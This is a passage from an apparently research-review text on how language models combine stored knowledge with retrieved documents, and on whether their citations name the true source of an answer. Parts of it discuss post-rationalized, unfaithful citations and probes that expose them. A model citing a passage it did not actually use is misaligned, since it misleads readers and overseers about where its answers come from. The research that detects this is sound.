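*C* describes how keys vary in ordinary text and limits the damage to other facts. Multiplying Ŵ by k\* cancels the denominator and leaves exactly v\*, so the edited layer returns the new value for this subject. On a test with 10,000 facts, GPT-2 XL gave the intended answer 22.2% of the time before editing and 99.8% afterwards. The edits also carried over to other phrasings without spreading much to other subjects, as when someone changes one record in a database.

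However, a successful edit shows that a layer can supply a fact, but the unedited model may have stored the fact elsewhere. Geva and colleagues cite a 2023 result by Hase and colleagues, who changed facts by editing layers other than the ones where causal tracing had located them. If a fact can be overwritten in several places, a successful edit is weak evidence of where the model originally stored it.

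The best evidence for reconstruction is in *Summing Up the Facts* by Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024). They studied Pythia-2.8B, a model with 2.8 billion parameters, on prompts such as "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of". Because the residual stream is a sum, they could split the logit of each possible answer into contributions from individual components. They also split the contribution of each attention head by the tokens it attended to, and found four mechanisms:

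- Subject heads attend to "Colosseum" and promote facts about it, such as "Rome" and "Italy".
- Relation heads attend to "country of" and promote many countries, almost regardless of the subject.
- Mixed heads attend to both and do both jobs.
- MLP layers promote many answers of the right type, here countries.

With made-up numbers, the contributions could add up like this:

| Contribution to the logit | Italy | Rome | Spain |
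|---|---|---|---|
| From the subject | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| From the relation | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Sum | 4 | 2 | 2 |

Italy stands out only when the two sources of information are added together. The subject heads also make the kind of mistake this account predicts. When the prompt was "Michael Jordan is from the country of", one of them still promoted "basketball".

These results come from a small, handwritten set of facts, and Chughtai and colleagues counted an answer as correct if it was among the model's top ten. The results also don't rule out lookup. The relation heads can narrow the answer to countries, but something in the weights still has to link the Colosseum to Italy, and some subject heads did extract the right attribute on their own. The additive account therefore describes how the model selects an answer better than it describes how the model stores one.

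Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, propose that the subject's vector holds all the subject's attributes added together, and that the MLP layer only selects the one needed to answer the question. They prove that this design needs a vector whose length grows with *R* log *N*, where *N* is the number of subjects and *R* the number of relations. Doubling the number of subjects therefore adds only a fixed amount to the required length.

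To see whether training produces this design, the researchers taught one-layer models random facts about 4,096 subjects. They then froze the trained layers and wrote a new set of random facts into the subject vectors. The frozen models answered many questions about the new facts correctly, which would be impossible if the MLP layer had stored the old facts.

The design should also lead to particular mistakes. When Ravfogel and colleagues made the vectors too short for 16 relations, 78–84% of the errors were answers with the right subject but the wrong relation, compared with 0.37% expected by chance. At one of these lengths, the model split its probability almost evenly between the right attribute and the subject's other attributes. The model might give the place where a person died as their birthplace. Such an answer is a real stored fact, much like the wrong entry that a model can fetch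 from a list in its context.

Evidence that large models work this way is weaker. In five pretrained models, Ravfogel and colleagues used a linear probe, a simple function trained to predict an attribute, to read many attributes from the activation at the subject's last token. On facts from Wikipedia that the models could recall, the probe's first choice was right 53–55% of the time, compared with 14–18% for always guessing the most common answer. This shows the attributes are present at that position, but not that the model selects its answer from them.

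A model may also infer an answer that its weights don't contain. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) uses the example of where Oasis played its first show. A model that never stored this fact might reason that the band formed in Manchester, that the Boardwalk was a well-known club there and that it hosted new bands. It would then reach the correct answer, "the Boardwalk", by inference instead of recall. The paper treats such inference as one of three ways in which written reasoning might help with factual questions, along with producing a wider range of guesses and making stored facts easier to recall.

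The two accounts are therefore compatible for a simple fact, because the weights can store a specific link between subject and attribute while several weak signals combine to select it. This matters when a model reports its source, since a fact recalled from the weights, unlike one recalled from context, may not be held whole in any single passage or component. The model could accurately say that the fact came "from my training", but to name a particular book it would have to recall or guess the title as a separate fact.

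### When a document contradicts the weights

In *Competition of Mechanisms*, Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024) studied how copying from the prompt competes with recall from the weights, using prompts such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". They gave 10,000 of these to GPT-2 small (117 million parameters), which rated the false answer ("Google") more likely than the true one in 96% of them. In the early layers, the signal for the false answer was strongest where that word appeared, and the signal for the true answer was strongest at the subject. The two signals began to compete at the end of the prompt only in later layers, where attention had more influence than the MLP layers.

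The two attention heads that most favored "Apple" attended to "Google" and lowered its logit, without doing much to raise that of "Apple". Disabling both heads reduced the share of true answers from 4.13% to 0.65%. Multiplying their attention to the false word by five raised the share to about 50%. In Pythia-6.9B, the same change to three heads raised it from 30% to 50%. An answer from the weights can thus depend on the model attending to the false word in the document and suppressing it.

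*Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict* (2024) describes the competition as one between memory heads and context heads in the later layers. Removing context heads increased the models' use of memory by 44.0%, and removing memory heads increased their use of the context by 38.5%.

Other work suggests that the two kinds of recall use partly different components. In *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers*, Wang, Tse and Zhu (2025) studied heads whose output conveys which task the examples in the prompt demonstrate, such as giving a country's capital. In models with about a billion parameters, the most important heads for tasks that use stored knowledge mostly differed from those for tasks that require reading a passage, except in one model without attention. But the reading tasks included judging sentiment and detecting hate speech, so the difference may reflect the type of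 task as much as the source of the information.

The findings from GPT-2 may not extend far to other models. In *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025) reproduced most of Ortu and colleagues' results on the original two models. In Llama 3.1 8B, however, they found only one head that strongly promoted the false answer. Disabling it, or boosting the two heads that most favored the true answer, raised the share of true answers only from 15% to 22%. Their method for finding such heads may work poorly on this model, or the mechanism may be spread over more heads.

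The wording of the prompt mattered as much as the heads. When Dotsinski and colleagues replaced the repeated sentence with a question ("What company developed iPhone? Answer:"), the share of true answers from GPT-2 small rose from 5% to 50%, with no change to the model's internals. Much of the copying apparently came from completing a repeated sentence. The original prompts for GPT-2 small were also unrepresentative, since more than half were about vehicles or electronics, and many of those products' names contained the answer, such as "Microsoft Office 2007". On most other topics, boosting the same two heads still left the false answer ahead.

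### The effect of a claim's authority

Some documents also seem more trustworthy than others. In *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?*, Shih, Winnicki and Cao (2026) changed only how the prompt presented a false claim. The high-authority context read "The grass is definitely purple." The low-authority context read "There is an unverified rumor that the grass is purple." They then asked the model for the color of the grass and compared its logits for 12 colors. They tested two Qwen2.5 models, Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-2-7B.

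They computed a steering direction for authority by contrasting high-authority with low-authority prompts, all of which made true claims. Context and memory therefore agreed, so the direction could not simply encode whether the model was about to follow a false claim. They then used the direction to steer the model on false claims.

In the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, adding the direction at one layer raised the rate at which the model followed low-authority claims from 0.14 to 0.76. Subtracting it lowered the rate for high-authority claims from 0.90 to 0.06. A random direction of the same length had a much smaller effect. In 76% of examples, the color named in the context gained more than any of the other 11, so the steering did not favor a particular color.

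The effect also extended beyond the words "definitely" and "rumor". Shih and colleagues built further directions from the credibility of the source, the evidence it cited and the degree of consensus, and each direction worked on prompts that used the other cues. However, changing the stated confidence from "I might be wrong" to "I am certain" moved Qwen's choices by only about 0.01, and the direction computed from that contrast had little effect.

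Steering can push activations to values that they would never reach in normal use, so its success doesn't show that the model ordinarily chooses between context and memory in this way. To test that, Shih and colleagues exchanged naturally occurring values. They paired a high-authority prompt with a low-authority prompt about the same false claim and measured how far each activation *h* lay along the authority direction *s*. If these positions are z_H and z_L, the low-authority activation becomes

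h′ = h + (z_H − z_L)s

and everything else in it stays the same. They also made the reverse change in the high-authority prompt, and repeated both swaps at eight layers. If *H* and *L* are the original rates of following the context under high and low authority, and *H′* and *L′* are the rates after the swaps, then

gap closure = [(L′ − L) + (H − H′)] / (H − L)

If the rates start at 0.9 and 0.1 and the swaps change them to 0.6 and 0.4, the gap closure is (0.3 + 0.3) / 0.8 = 75%.

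The swaps closed 68% of the gap in Qwen, 56% in Llama and 30% in OLMo, while swaps along random directions closed almost none of it. The formula adds the changes in both directions, so the score would be 200% if each swap moved the rate all the way to the other prompt's rate. A score of 68% therefore means that each swap moved the rate about a third of the way, on average.

The result is most convincing for Qwen. Shih and colleagues also tried random directions that matched the ordinary variation in each model's activations. The authority direction had seven times the effect of the strongest random direction in Qwen, but only 1.2 times in Llama, and the difference in OLMo was marginal.

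Exchanging values along more directions changed Qwen's choices further. On facts not used to find the directions, the average swap moved the rate 33% of the way with one direction and 69% with two. But directions computed after shuffling the authority labels did at least as well in all 99 trials, so the extra directions affected the choice but had no special connection to authority.

### Moving the direction to another task

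A direction that controls the choice for colors might not do so for other facts. Shih and colleagues built a second task about what objects are made of. There, Qwen followed the false claim 58% of the time under high authority and 2% under low authority. They then computed a direction from each task and tested both directions on both tasks, always exchanging values between prompts from the task under test:

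| Task under test | Direction from the same task | Direction from the other task |
|---|---|---|
| Materials | 57% of the gap closed | 9% |
| Colors | 74% | 21% |

On the materials task, the best control direction closed 4% of the gap, so the imported color direction had little effect of its own. The values along the direction transferred much better. When Shih and colleagues inserted values from color prompts along the materials direction, the swaps closed 68% of the gap. (The earlier figure for colors in Qwen is the same by coincidence.) When they broke the match between the values and high or low authority, the swaps closed 8%.

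The direction computed on the color task did little on the materials task, but values from the color task worked well when used with the materials direction. Average values for high and low authority worked about as well as values from individual prompts, so the effect didn't depend on details of particular color questions. Someone who wants to make a model rely more on its documents therefore can't assume that a direction computed on one kind of fact will work on another.

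### Information that is present but may not be used

The last experiment by Shih and colleagues distinguishes between information that is decodable and information that the model causally uses. Information is decodable if a probe can recover it from the model's activations, and causally used if changing it in the activations changes the model's behavior in the expected way.

Shih and colleagues computed authority directions from facts about states and tested them on facts about countries, and vice versa. Position along the direction from the other set distinguished high-authority from low-authority prompts almost perfectly, with an AUROC between 0.995 and 1.000. The authority of the claim also changed how often the model followed the context, by 0.45 for countries and 0.49 for states. Yet when they swapped values along that direction in each of the 28 layers separately, the largest effect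 was 0.014 for countries and 0.038 for states.

Adding redundant sentences to the prompt further widened the gap between how well authority could be decoded and how much it affected the model's choices. These sentences only identified each entity with itself and told the model to output each candidate answer unchanged. They reduced the effect of authority from 0.45 to 0.12 for countries and from 0.49 to 0.07 for states, but authority remained almost perfectly decodable. A probe would therefore have given nearly the same reading with or without the added sentences. Irrelevant padding had a similar effect.

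The model may still use the information that the probe reads. Shih and colleagues swapped states and countries at only one layer at a time. The strong results for colors came from swaps at eight layers, and single swaps had smaller effects for colors too. Since the wording did change the model's choices, the model must have used some information about authority, but the experiment shows that a nearly perfect probe is not enough to identify that information.

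The same caution applies to the attributes that Ravfogel and colleagues read from pretrained models, and to any detector of an answer's source. A probe with an AUROC near 1 might show that the activations contain a record of whether "Paris" came from the document or the weights, but the model could still report a source without using that record. To test whether the model uses it, an experimenter would have to change the record while keeping the document and the answer fixed, and see whether the report changes.

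## Supporting a claim and being its source

A reader can take a citation to mean both that the passage supports the statement and that the model made the statement because of the passage. Anyone who has the passage can check whether it supports the statement, but they can't tell from the text alone whether it led the model to make the statement, because that depends on how the model produced its answer.

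Most work on citations has measured whether the source supports the claim. *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) proposed a standard called Attributable to Identified Sources. Human annotators first judged whether they could understand a model's statement, then whether the source supported everything in it. *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (Worledge, Shen and colleagues, 2023) restates the test as whether a person would accept "According to P, s", where P is the source and s is the statement. "According to the encyclopedia, the capital of France is Paris" passes this test even if the model never saw the encyclopedia.

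Worledge and colleagues use the term "corroborative attribution" for identifying sources that support a statement. A source corroborates a statement if it contains the same words, a paraphrase of them, or text from which the statement follows. This doesn't depend on how the model produced the statement, so the same sources would corroborate it if another model had written it.

Contributive attribution concerns how much a source affected a particular model's output. Worledge and colleagues define it for training data, by comparing the model with one trained without the source. For text in the context, they suggest comparing the answer with the one the model would give without the source. Either comparison needs a rule for what counts as a different answer. In their example, a model gives the Moon's diameter as 3,475 kilometers. If it would have given "3,475,000 meters" without the source,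 the source did not contribute, because the meaning is the same. If it would have given "At least 3,000 kilometers", the source did contribute.

### Correct, faithful and post-rationalized citations

*Correctness is not Faithfulness in Retrieval Augmented Generation Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2025) defines a citation as correct if the cited passage supports the claim, and as faithful if the passage was also in the context and had a causal effect on the claim. In post-rationalization, the model produces an answer from its weights and then finds a passage that agrees with it. Earlier papers often use "faithfulness" for what Wallat and colleagues call correctness, so a high faithfulness score may measure only support.

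Their example is the question "What is the capital of Germany?", which the model answers with "Berlin". A cited passage can fall into any of four groups:

| | The passage influenced the claim | The passage did not influence the claim |
|---|---|---|
| It supports the claim | "The capital of Germany is Berlin" (faithful) | "The capital of Germany is Berlin" (correct but post-rationalized) |
| It does not support the claim | "Bonn is no longer the capital" (used, but no proof of Berlin) | "Berlin has the best night-life" (wrong) |

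Only the process differs in the top row. The night-life passage contains the word "Berlin" but not the claim that Berlin is the capital, and a model that only matches words might still cite it.

A citation can be both correct and faithful even when the answer is wrong. This happens, for example, if the context contains "The capital of France is Tokyo" and the model copies "Tokyo" from that sentence and cites it.

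Some systems cannot give faithful citations because the model answers first and a separate search then finds passages that agree. As Wallat and colleagues point out, those passages cannot have shaped the answer. Citations that a model writes along with its answer may be faithful, but they aren't guaranteed to be.

### Having a reason and believing for that reason

Philosophers draw a similar distinction. Suppose a juror has heard a sound alibi but believes the defendant is innocent because he has a kind face. The juror has a good reason for the belief but doesn't hold it for that reason. Korcz (1997), in *Recent Work On The Basing Relation*, calls such a belief justifiable but not justified. The missing connection between the belief and the alibi is called the basing relation.

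The most common account is causal and requires the reason to cause the belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Basing Relation* gives a standard counterexample from Alvin Plantinga. A man sees Sylvia, gets rattled, drops his tea and scalds his leg, and so comes to believe that his leg hurts. His belief that he sees Sylvia helps cause his belief about his leg but is not his evidence for it. The reason therefore has to cause the belief in the right way, and philosophers disagree about what that way is.

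Keith Lehrer objects that a reason can be the basis of a belief without causing it. In his example, a lawyer's client has committed seven murders, and everyone assumes he committed an eighth. A tarot reading makes the lawyer certain that the client is innocent of the eighth, and the lawyer then discovers a complicated argument that proves it. The murders are so gruesome that the argument could never have convinced the lawyer without the tarot reading. Lehrer holds that the argument nevertheless gives the lawyer knowledge. Alvin Goldman found the example "unconvincing", since the lawyer believes in his client's innocence only because of the tarot reading.

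Marshall Swain's counterfactual account was meant to handle the lawyer case. On this account, a reason can also be the basis of a belief if it would have caused the belief in the absence of the actual cause, with the person's other beliefs and reasons changed as little as possible. Joseph Tolliver's counterexample is a student who measures a pendulum's length and calculates its period, and who also knows how to calculate length from period. If the student had held both beliefs without taking the measurement, the belief about the period would have caused the belief about the length. Swain's account therefore seems to make the belief about the period a basis for the belief about the length, even though the student inferred the period from the length.

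Much of this applies to models. A model could refuse to answer until a relevant document appears, then answer "Paris" from its weights. The document would support the answer and help cause it, but it would not be the source, just as Sylvia was not evidence of a scald. Wallat and colleagues exclude this case by requiring information to flow from the document to the claim. Direction matters here, as in the pendulum example, because in post-rationalization the answer leads the model to the passage. Swain's account would be too permissive for citations. It could count an unused document as the basis of an answer just because the model would have used it if its weights had not contained the answer.

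Models are easier to test than the lawyer because an experimenter can rerun a model without the document, while nobody can repeat the lawyer's week without the cards.

Accounts that depend on what a person thinks of their reasons are hard to apply to language models. On some of them, a belief is based on a reason if the person takes it to be a good reason, so applying them to a model would require first settling whether it takes anything to be a reason. Bondy (2017), in *Epistemic basing relation*, also describes accounts based on what people would say if asked to defend their beliefs. Applied to a model, such an account would make everything the model reports about its sources true by definition, so no experiment could expose a false report. The link between basing and physical processes is disputed even for humans. Moore (2023), in *Can the Epistemic Basing Relation be a Brain Process?*,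 argues that beliefs cannot be based on brain processing. Tracing an answer to a document requires only a causal explanation and leaves open whether models have beliefs or justification.

Most people believe that tigers are native to Asia but can't remember how they learned it. Philosophers disagree about whether the forgotten evidence is still the basis of the belief. The same question applies to a model's parametric knowledge, such as a fact about Paris, because it came from training documents that the model usually can't name.

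### From "in the context" to "the source"

The inference that a citation invites has a premise that readers rarely state:

1. The passage was in the context when the model answered.
2. The passage supports the answer.
3. If a passage in the context supports an answer, the answer came from that passage.
4. So the answer came from the passage.

A log of the run can establish the first premise, and reading the passage can establish the second. The third is not true in general, because an answer that comes from the model's weights can also agree with the passage.

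How much the agreement shows depends on how likely it would have been without the passage:

odds after seeing agreement = odds before × P(agreement | from the document) / P(agreement | from the weights)

For the capital of France, the two probabilities might be 0.99 and 0.98. Their ratio is about 1.01, so the agreement is almost no evidence about the source. Bayram's passphrases were five random characters long. Even if they were all lowercase letters, a guess would match only about once in 12 million tries, so agreement would be overwhelming evidence that the model used the context. The third premise is therefore a good approximation for private files and yesterday's prices, but a poor one for widely known facts.

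Agreement between a passage and an answer shows even less if the model chose the passage because it agreed. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, argue that a citation picked after the answer will match it by construction. A check for support would then pass no matter how the model produced the answer. They call support necessary but not sufficient for an accurate citation.

A better third premise would be that the answer depended on the passage. Researchers test this by removing the passage or changing its contents, and the two tests can give opposite results.

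### When the model knows the answer and also reads it

Suppose a model has "Paris" in its weights, reads "The capital of France is Paris" and answers "Paris".

In a removal test, the experimenter takes the document away and asks again. In *Did the Model Use That?*, Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) have the model answer four more times without the information. They count the information as influential if the original answer matched it and at most one of the four new answers does. They count it as non-influential if the original answer didn't match it or at least three of the new ones do. Otherwise they leave the case unscored. They also use the test to label training data. Here all four new answers would presumably be "Paris", so the document would count as non-influential. Zhou and colleagues accept this consequence because their test measures whether the answer depends on the information,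 and a document that only reinforces an answer the model would give anyway does not count as influential.

A substitution test keeps the document but changes its content. Abbas and colleagues replace a value everywhere in the retrieved passages, including the titles, with a false one. They conclude that the original answer came from the context if the model then reports the false value, and from memory if it repeats the old one. They discard cases where the model gives both values or neither. They also exclude values that appear in the question, which they can't edit. If the model in the example would answer "Tokyo" after the change, its original answer counts as coming from the document.

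The same document therefore fails one test and passes the other. If A(*w*, *d*) is the answer when the weights hold *w* and the document contains *d*, the three runs are:

- A(Paris, Paris) = Paris in the original run
- A(Paris, nothing) = Paris in the removal test
- A(Paris, Tokyo) = Tokyo in the substitution test

These results are consistent because the tests compare the original run with different alternatives. Removal tests whether the model can produce the answer from its weights alone, while substitution makes the document conflict with the weights and tests whether the answer follows the document.

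Neither alternative is the original run, in which the document and the weights agreed. At least three processes would produce all three results:

| Process | Source of "Paris" in the original run |
|---|---|
| Copy the answer from the document if it is there, and otherwise use the weights | The document |
| Answer from the weights, but switch to the document if the two conflict | The weights |
| Add up the support from both and give the answer with the highest total | Both |

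The additive process fits if, for example, the weights add 3 points to "Paris" and the document adds 5 points to whichever city it names. "Paris" then gets 8 points in the original run and 3 in the removal test, and it wins both because no other city gets any points. In the substitution test, the document names "Tokyo", which beats "Paris" by 5 points to 3.

In an example by Jonathan Kvanvig, which Korcz discusses, a timer switches on a lamp at 7:00 while a person stands ready to do so if the timer fails. The lamp would have come on without the timer, but the timer switched it on. If a model copies from the document first, the document corresponds to the timer and the weights to the person. Removing the document wouldn't change the answer, so a removal test misses the actual source. The additive process is more like a table with four legs at the corners and a fifth in the center, where either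 the four or the one could hold it up. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the table to illustrate a belief with two sufficient reasons, and concludes that such a belief is based on both.

Kevin McCain's version of the causal account suggests a way around the problem by testing each cause with any redundant causes set aside. For a model, that would mean deleting "Paris" from the weights and seeing whether the document is enough to produce the answer. A practical substitute is to test the model on a fact it never learned. But success on that test would show only that the model can use such a document, and it might still treat familiar facts differently.

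Substitution can also miss a real source. If the model still answers "Paris" after the document is changed to say "Tokyo", Abbas and colleagues attribute the original answer to memory. But the model might have copied "Paris" from the document and fallen back on memory only when "Tokyo" made the document absurd. Wallat and colleagues allow for this. They say that when the relevant part of a faithfully cited document is altered, the model should either change its answer or reach the old one another way, such as from memory. The result also depends on the false value. In the two models that Abbas and colleagues tested for this, the share of answers attributed to memory rose as they moved the false date further from the true one. Some models gave both values and disputed the source.

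Running both tests on the same question gives more information than either alone:

| Answer without the document | Answer with "Tokyo" in the document | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Paris | Tokyo | The model doesn't need the document but follows it in this conflict |
| Paris | Paris | The weights are enough, and the model doesn't follow the document in this conflict |
| Another city, or none | Tokyo | The model needs the document and takes the answer from it |
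| Another city, or none | Paris | The document prompts an answer that its content doesn't determine |

The third row is the clearest case of a source. The fourth row is the model that refuses to answer until it sees a document. The first row is the hard case, and the test used for it should depend on the purpose. Removal shows whether the document supplied anything the model lacked, while substitution shows whether an error in the document would reach the user. Researchers would have to look inside the original run to find out which process produced "Paris", for example by measuring how much the attention heads that read the document added to the logit of "Paris".

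### Whether a reader should care

One could object that someone who only wants to know the capital of France doesn't need to know how the model arrived at its answer, as long as the cited passage is reliable and supports it. Similarly, the jury in Lehrer's example needs the argument for the client's innocence, which is equally good whether the lawyer was convinced by it or by the cards. A separate search after the model answers might even find a better passage than the one it used.

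The objection is right for a reader who opens the passage and can judge it, but readers also use citations in ways that depend on where the answer came from.

One approach is to treat the model and the document as two witnesses. Suppose each is right 80% of the time, their errors are independent, and the question has two possible answers. Both are right in 64% of cases and both wrong in 4%, so when they agree they are right 0.64 / 0.68 ≈ 94% of the time. If the model copied the document, there is only one witness and the figure stays at 80%. Zhou and colleagues similarly argue that a model corroborates a user's suggestion if it would have given that answer anyway, but adds no evidence if it adopted the suggestion.

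An unfaithful citation can therefore be better evidence than a faithful one. Abbas and colleagues disagree, arguing that a passage cannot confirm a claim it did not produce. They are right if the model searched several passages for one that agreed and ignored the others, because some agreement was then likely from the start. If there was only one passage, and the system retrieved it without knowing the answer, their view seems too strong. Even then, the agreement is weaker evidence than the calculation suggests if the model learned the fact from the same encyclopedia. A reader who sees only the citation can't tell which of these situations applies.

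The source also matters when documents change. Suppose a shop's assistant program quotes a price of $40 and cites the current price list. The shop can change the answer by editing the list if the price came from there, but if it came from the model's weights and merely matched the list, the program may keep quoting $40 after the price goes up. Checking the citation before the increase would not have revealed this problem, because the citation was correct then. Similarly, when the list and the answer contain the same wrong price, correcting the list will fix the answer only if the program follows the list. Worledge and colleagues also note that corroborative sources offer little help in correcting a model's behavior.

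Readers often don't check whether a cited passage supports the answer, and in law or medicine they may be unable to. They may instead trust the citation because they assume the model worked from the document. The model could still have misread the document, but without that assumption, readers would have even less reason to trust an unchecked citation.

*Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani et al., 2025) tested how citations affect trust. In the study, 303 participants each asked a chatbot ten questions of their own and rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. ChatGPT wrote the answers, which appeared with zero, one or five citations. Some participants saw links from a web search based on the answer, while others saw links taken at random from earlier participants' questions.

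The average rating was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The difference between one and five was not significant. In a regression that also accounted for age, education and other characteristics, having citations raised trust by 0.39 points and random links lowered it by 0.27, so random citations left trust about 0.13 points higher than no citations. Ding and colleagues conclude that even random citations raise trust, but the evidence for this is weak because the gain is small next to standard errors of about 0.09 on each of the two estimates, and the regression treats one person's ten ratings as if they came from ten people.

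Checking whether a citation supports an answer mainly protects the few readers who do it. Participants moved the mouse over a link to see its address for only 193 of the 1,976 answers with citations, just under 10%. When they checked a random citation, their average trust was 7.55, not significantly different from their trust in answers with no citation.

None of the links in this experiment could have been sources, because the search took place after ChatGPT had written the answer, but the relevant ones still raised trust. Ding and colleagues did not ask participants where they thought the answers came from, so the ratings don't show whether people mistook the links for sources or just valued the chance to check.

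Wallat and colleagues propose that a model answering from its weights should either omit the citation or name "model memory" as the source. A reader could then look for a supporting passage without assuming the model had used one. In the France example, an accurate label might have to name both the document and the model's memory.

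## How often a cited document was not the source

In *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) checked how often the cited pages support the AI-written summaries Google shows above its search results. Over 40 days in March and April 2026, they entered 55,393 trending queries and collected 7,583 summaries. A language model split the summaries into 98,020 claims and compared each claim with the text of the pages its summary cited.

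The cited pages did not support 11.0% of the claims. They did not mention 7.0%, contradicted 2.7% and gave conflicting information on 1.4%. One summary described Artemis II as orbiting the Moon, although a cited page said the spacecraft would loop around the Moon without going into orbit. Two people rechecked 100 of the model's verdicts and, after settling their disagreements, agreed with 98. The 7.0% may still be too high, because Xu and colleagues left out cited pages on YouTube, Facebook and other social platforms, which may have contained some of the missing claims.

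Other audits found far less support. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) found that citations supported only 47.1% of the statements it could score in Google's summaries on medical topics. In *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026), which covered ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek, Amani, Lee and colleagues found that the citation right after a claim supported it in 30–46% of cases. Xu and colleagues accepted support from any page the summary cited, which explains part of the difference. Amani and colleagues also found claims whose only support was in search results the assistant had retrieved but never cited. At least 15–20% of claims had no support in any of the pages.

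None of these audits shows how many of the supported claims came from the cited pages. Many of the supported claims in Google's summaries probably did, because trending queries are often about events too recent for the model to have learned about in training. To study where a claim came from, researchers have altered the passages a model reads, either by planting the model's own words in another passage or by replacing a fact with a false one.

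### Planting words in another passage

Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) introduced the planting probe in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, an early version of their 2025 paper on citation faithfulness. They reason that adding irrelevant text to the context should not change a faithful citation if the answer stays the same.

Wallat and colleagues tested Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained to answer from retrieved documents. They used questions from Natural Questions, a collection of real user questions that Wikipedia pages answer. For each question, the model received five short passages and wrote an answer with citations. The researchers then took a phrase that the model had cited a source for, such as "Emperor penguin" in an answer about the biggest penguin, and added it to the end of a passage that the model had not cited for it. They had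 the model answer again and checked whether it now cited the altered passage for the same phrase. The added words "Emperor penguin" don't indicate which penguin is the biggest, so a model that based its citations on meaning should ignore them.

The result depended on which passage received the phrase:

| Passage that received the phrase | Cases where the model then cited it |
|---|---|
| A passage retrieved for an unrelated question | 12% (116 of 936) |
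| A passage the model had judged relevant but not cited | 57% (273 of 476) |
| A passage the model had cited for something else | 55% (290 of 525) |

In one case, the model named Carl Weathers as the actor who played Apollo Creed in *Rocky*. It cited the same two passages as before and a third about Richard Nixon's 1974 State of the Union address. The experimenters had added "Carl Weathers" to the third passage.

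The often-repeated figure of "up to 57%" is the highest of these three rates. It is the share of planted phrases that drew a citation when the new answer still contained the phrase. Wallat and colleagues started with 702 cases in that condition and dropped the 226 in which the phrase had disappeared. Counting all of those as failed plantings would lower the rate to 39%. Neither rate measures how often ordinary citations are unfaithful, because ordinary passages don't contain phrases copied from the model's answer. The paper's abstract goes beyond the experiment by applying the 57% to citations in general.

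The probe also assumes that the altered passage does not support the claim. To check this, the researchers later gave the model only the altered passage. The model produced the original phrase in 14–21% of cases, compared with at least 30% when given passages it had originally cited. The planted words therefore carried some information, though less than a real source.

### What would have happened without the planted words

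Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the probe on a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and added a control. When asked, for example, who plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*, the model correctly answered Heath Ledger and cited a passage from an article about him. They then added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman television episode, which had mentioned neither Ledger nor the film. The model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary, even though the article about Ledger was still in the context.

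Khan and Bhuyan required exactly one citation per sentence, so the model could cite the altered passage only by dropping its earlier citation, whereas Command R+ could keep the earlier one and add another. They also always planted the four consecutive words that had the most letters in the sentence. To score the second answer, they found the sentence that best matched the original one and checked which passage it cited.

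The control is a run with the same passages but without the planted words. Subtracting its result gives the part of the effect that the planting caused:

attributable rate = P(cites the passage | words planted) − P(cites the passage | no words planted)

If the model cited a passage in 20 of 100 cases with the planted words and in 5 of 100 without them, the planted words would account for 15 of the 20 percentage points.

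The main version of the test used passages that the model had received but not cited. The control rate is zero by design, because removing the planted words restores the original prompt. Khan and Bhuyan had the model always pick the most likely token, so it then repeats its original answer, which did not cite that passage. The citation moved for 52 of 371 sentences (14.0%) on Natural Questions, 9.1% on QAMPARI, whose questions have several answers, and 14.8% on HAGRID, which also draws on Wikipedia. The rate was 2.9% on RAGTruth, which uses other web pages and produces longer answers, so a rate from one set of questions is a poor guide to how a model behaves on others.

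A model might cite a passage from an unrelated question on its own, so the control rate for such passages has to be measured experimentally. Across all the models tested, this happened in 17 of 7,625 control runs (0.2%).

The control mattered most for passages that the model had already cited for a different sentence. Khan and Bhuyan picked these passages because the model cited them, so a high citation rate alone doesn't show post-rationalization. The model cited the altered passage somewhere in the new answer in 79–90% of cases, but without any planted words the rate was 100% on all four sets of questions. Altering the passage led some answers to stop citing it, so the attributable rate was negative, between −10 and −21 points. When Khan and Bhuyan counted only citations attached to the sentence whose words they had planted, the attributable rate was 11–20%.

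This problem probably doesn't affect the similar figure of 55% for Command R+, because Wallat and colleagues also checked whether the citation belonged to the same phrase. But the choice of cases can easily produce a large number.

Even with the control, a moved citation has two interpretations. Khan and Bhuyan treat it as a sign that the model attaches citations by matching words. They acknowledge that the model might instead be following its instructions, which told it to answer only from the passages. After the planting, the plot summary does contain "Heath Ledger plays the", next to text about the Joker. Khan and Bhuyan did not read a sample of cases to see how often this explanation fits.

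A moved citation also doesn't show that the answer came from the weights, because the model could have read Heath Ledger's name in the right article and then cited the wrong passage. A model could also answer from its weights, then look for a passage that supports the answer and cite it. Planting a few words elsewhere would not move that citation, so the probe would miss it. The attributable rate therefore measures how easily a few matching words can redirect a citation, and the true share of unfaithful citations could be higher or lower.

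### Rewarding only the right answer

Developers increasingly train search agents by reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards. The model attempts many questions, a program compares its final answers with known solutions, and training makes attempts like the successful ones more likely. The reward doesn't depend on the citation, so the agent isn't penalized for citing the wrong passage. It might still learn to cite the passage it used as it learns to search and read more carefully.

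Khan and Bhuyan compared Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with three agents that other researchers had trained from it. Search-R1 and ReSearch learned from rewards for the final answer, while R-Search also earned rewards for steps in its search. All four models received the same instructions and the same five passages per question. These are the attributable rates for passages the model had not cited:

| Questions | Original model | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
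|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 14.0% | 12.8% | 14.1% | 14.7% |
| QAMPARI | 9.1% | 13.4% | 7.5% | 12.2% |
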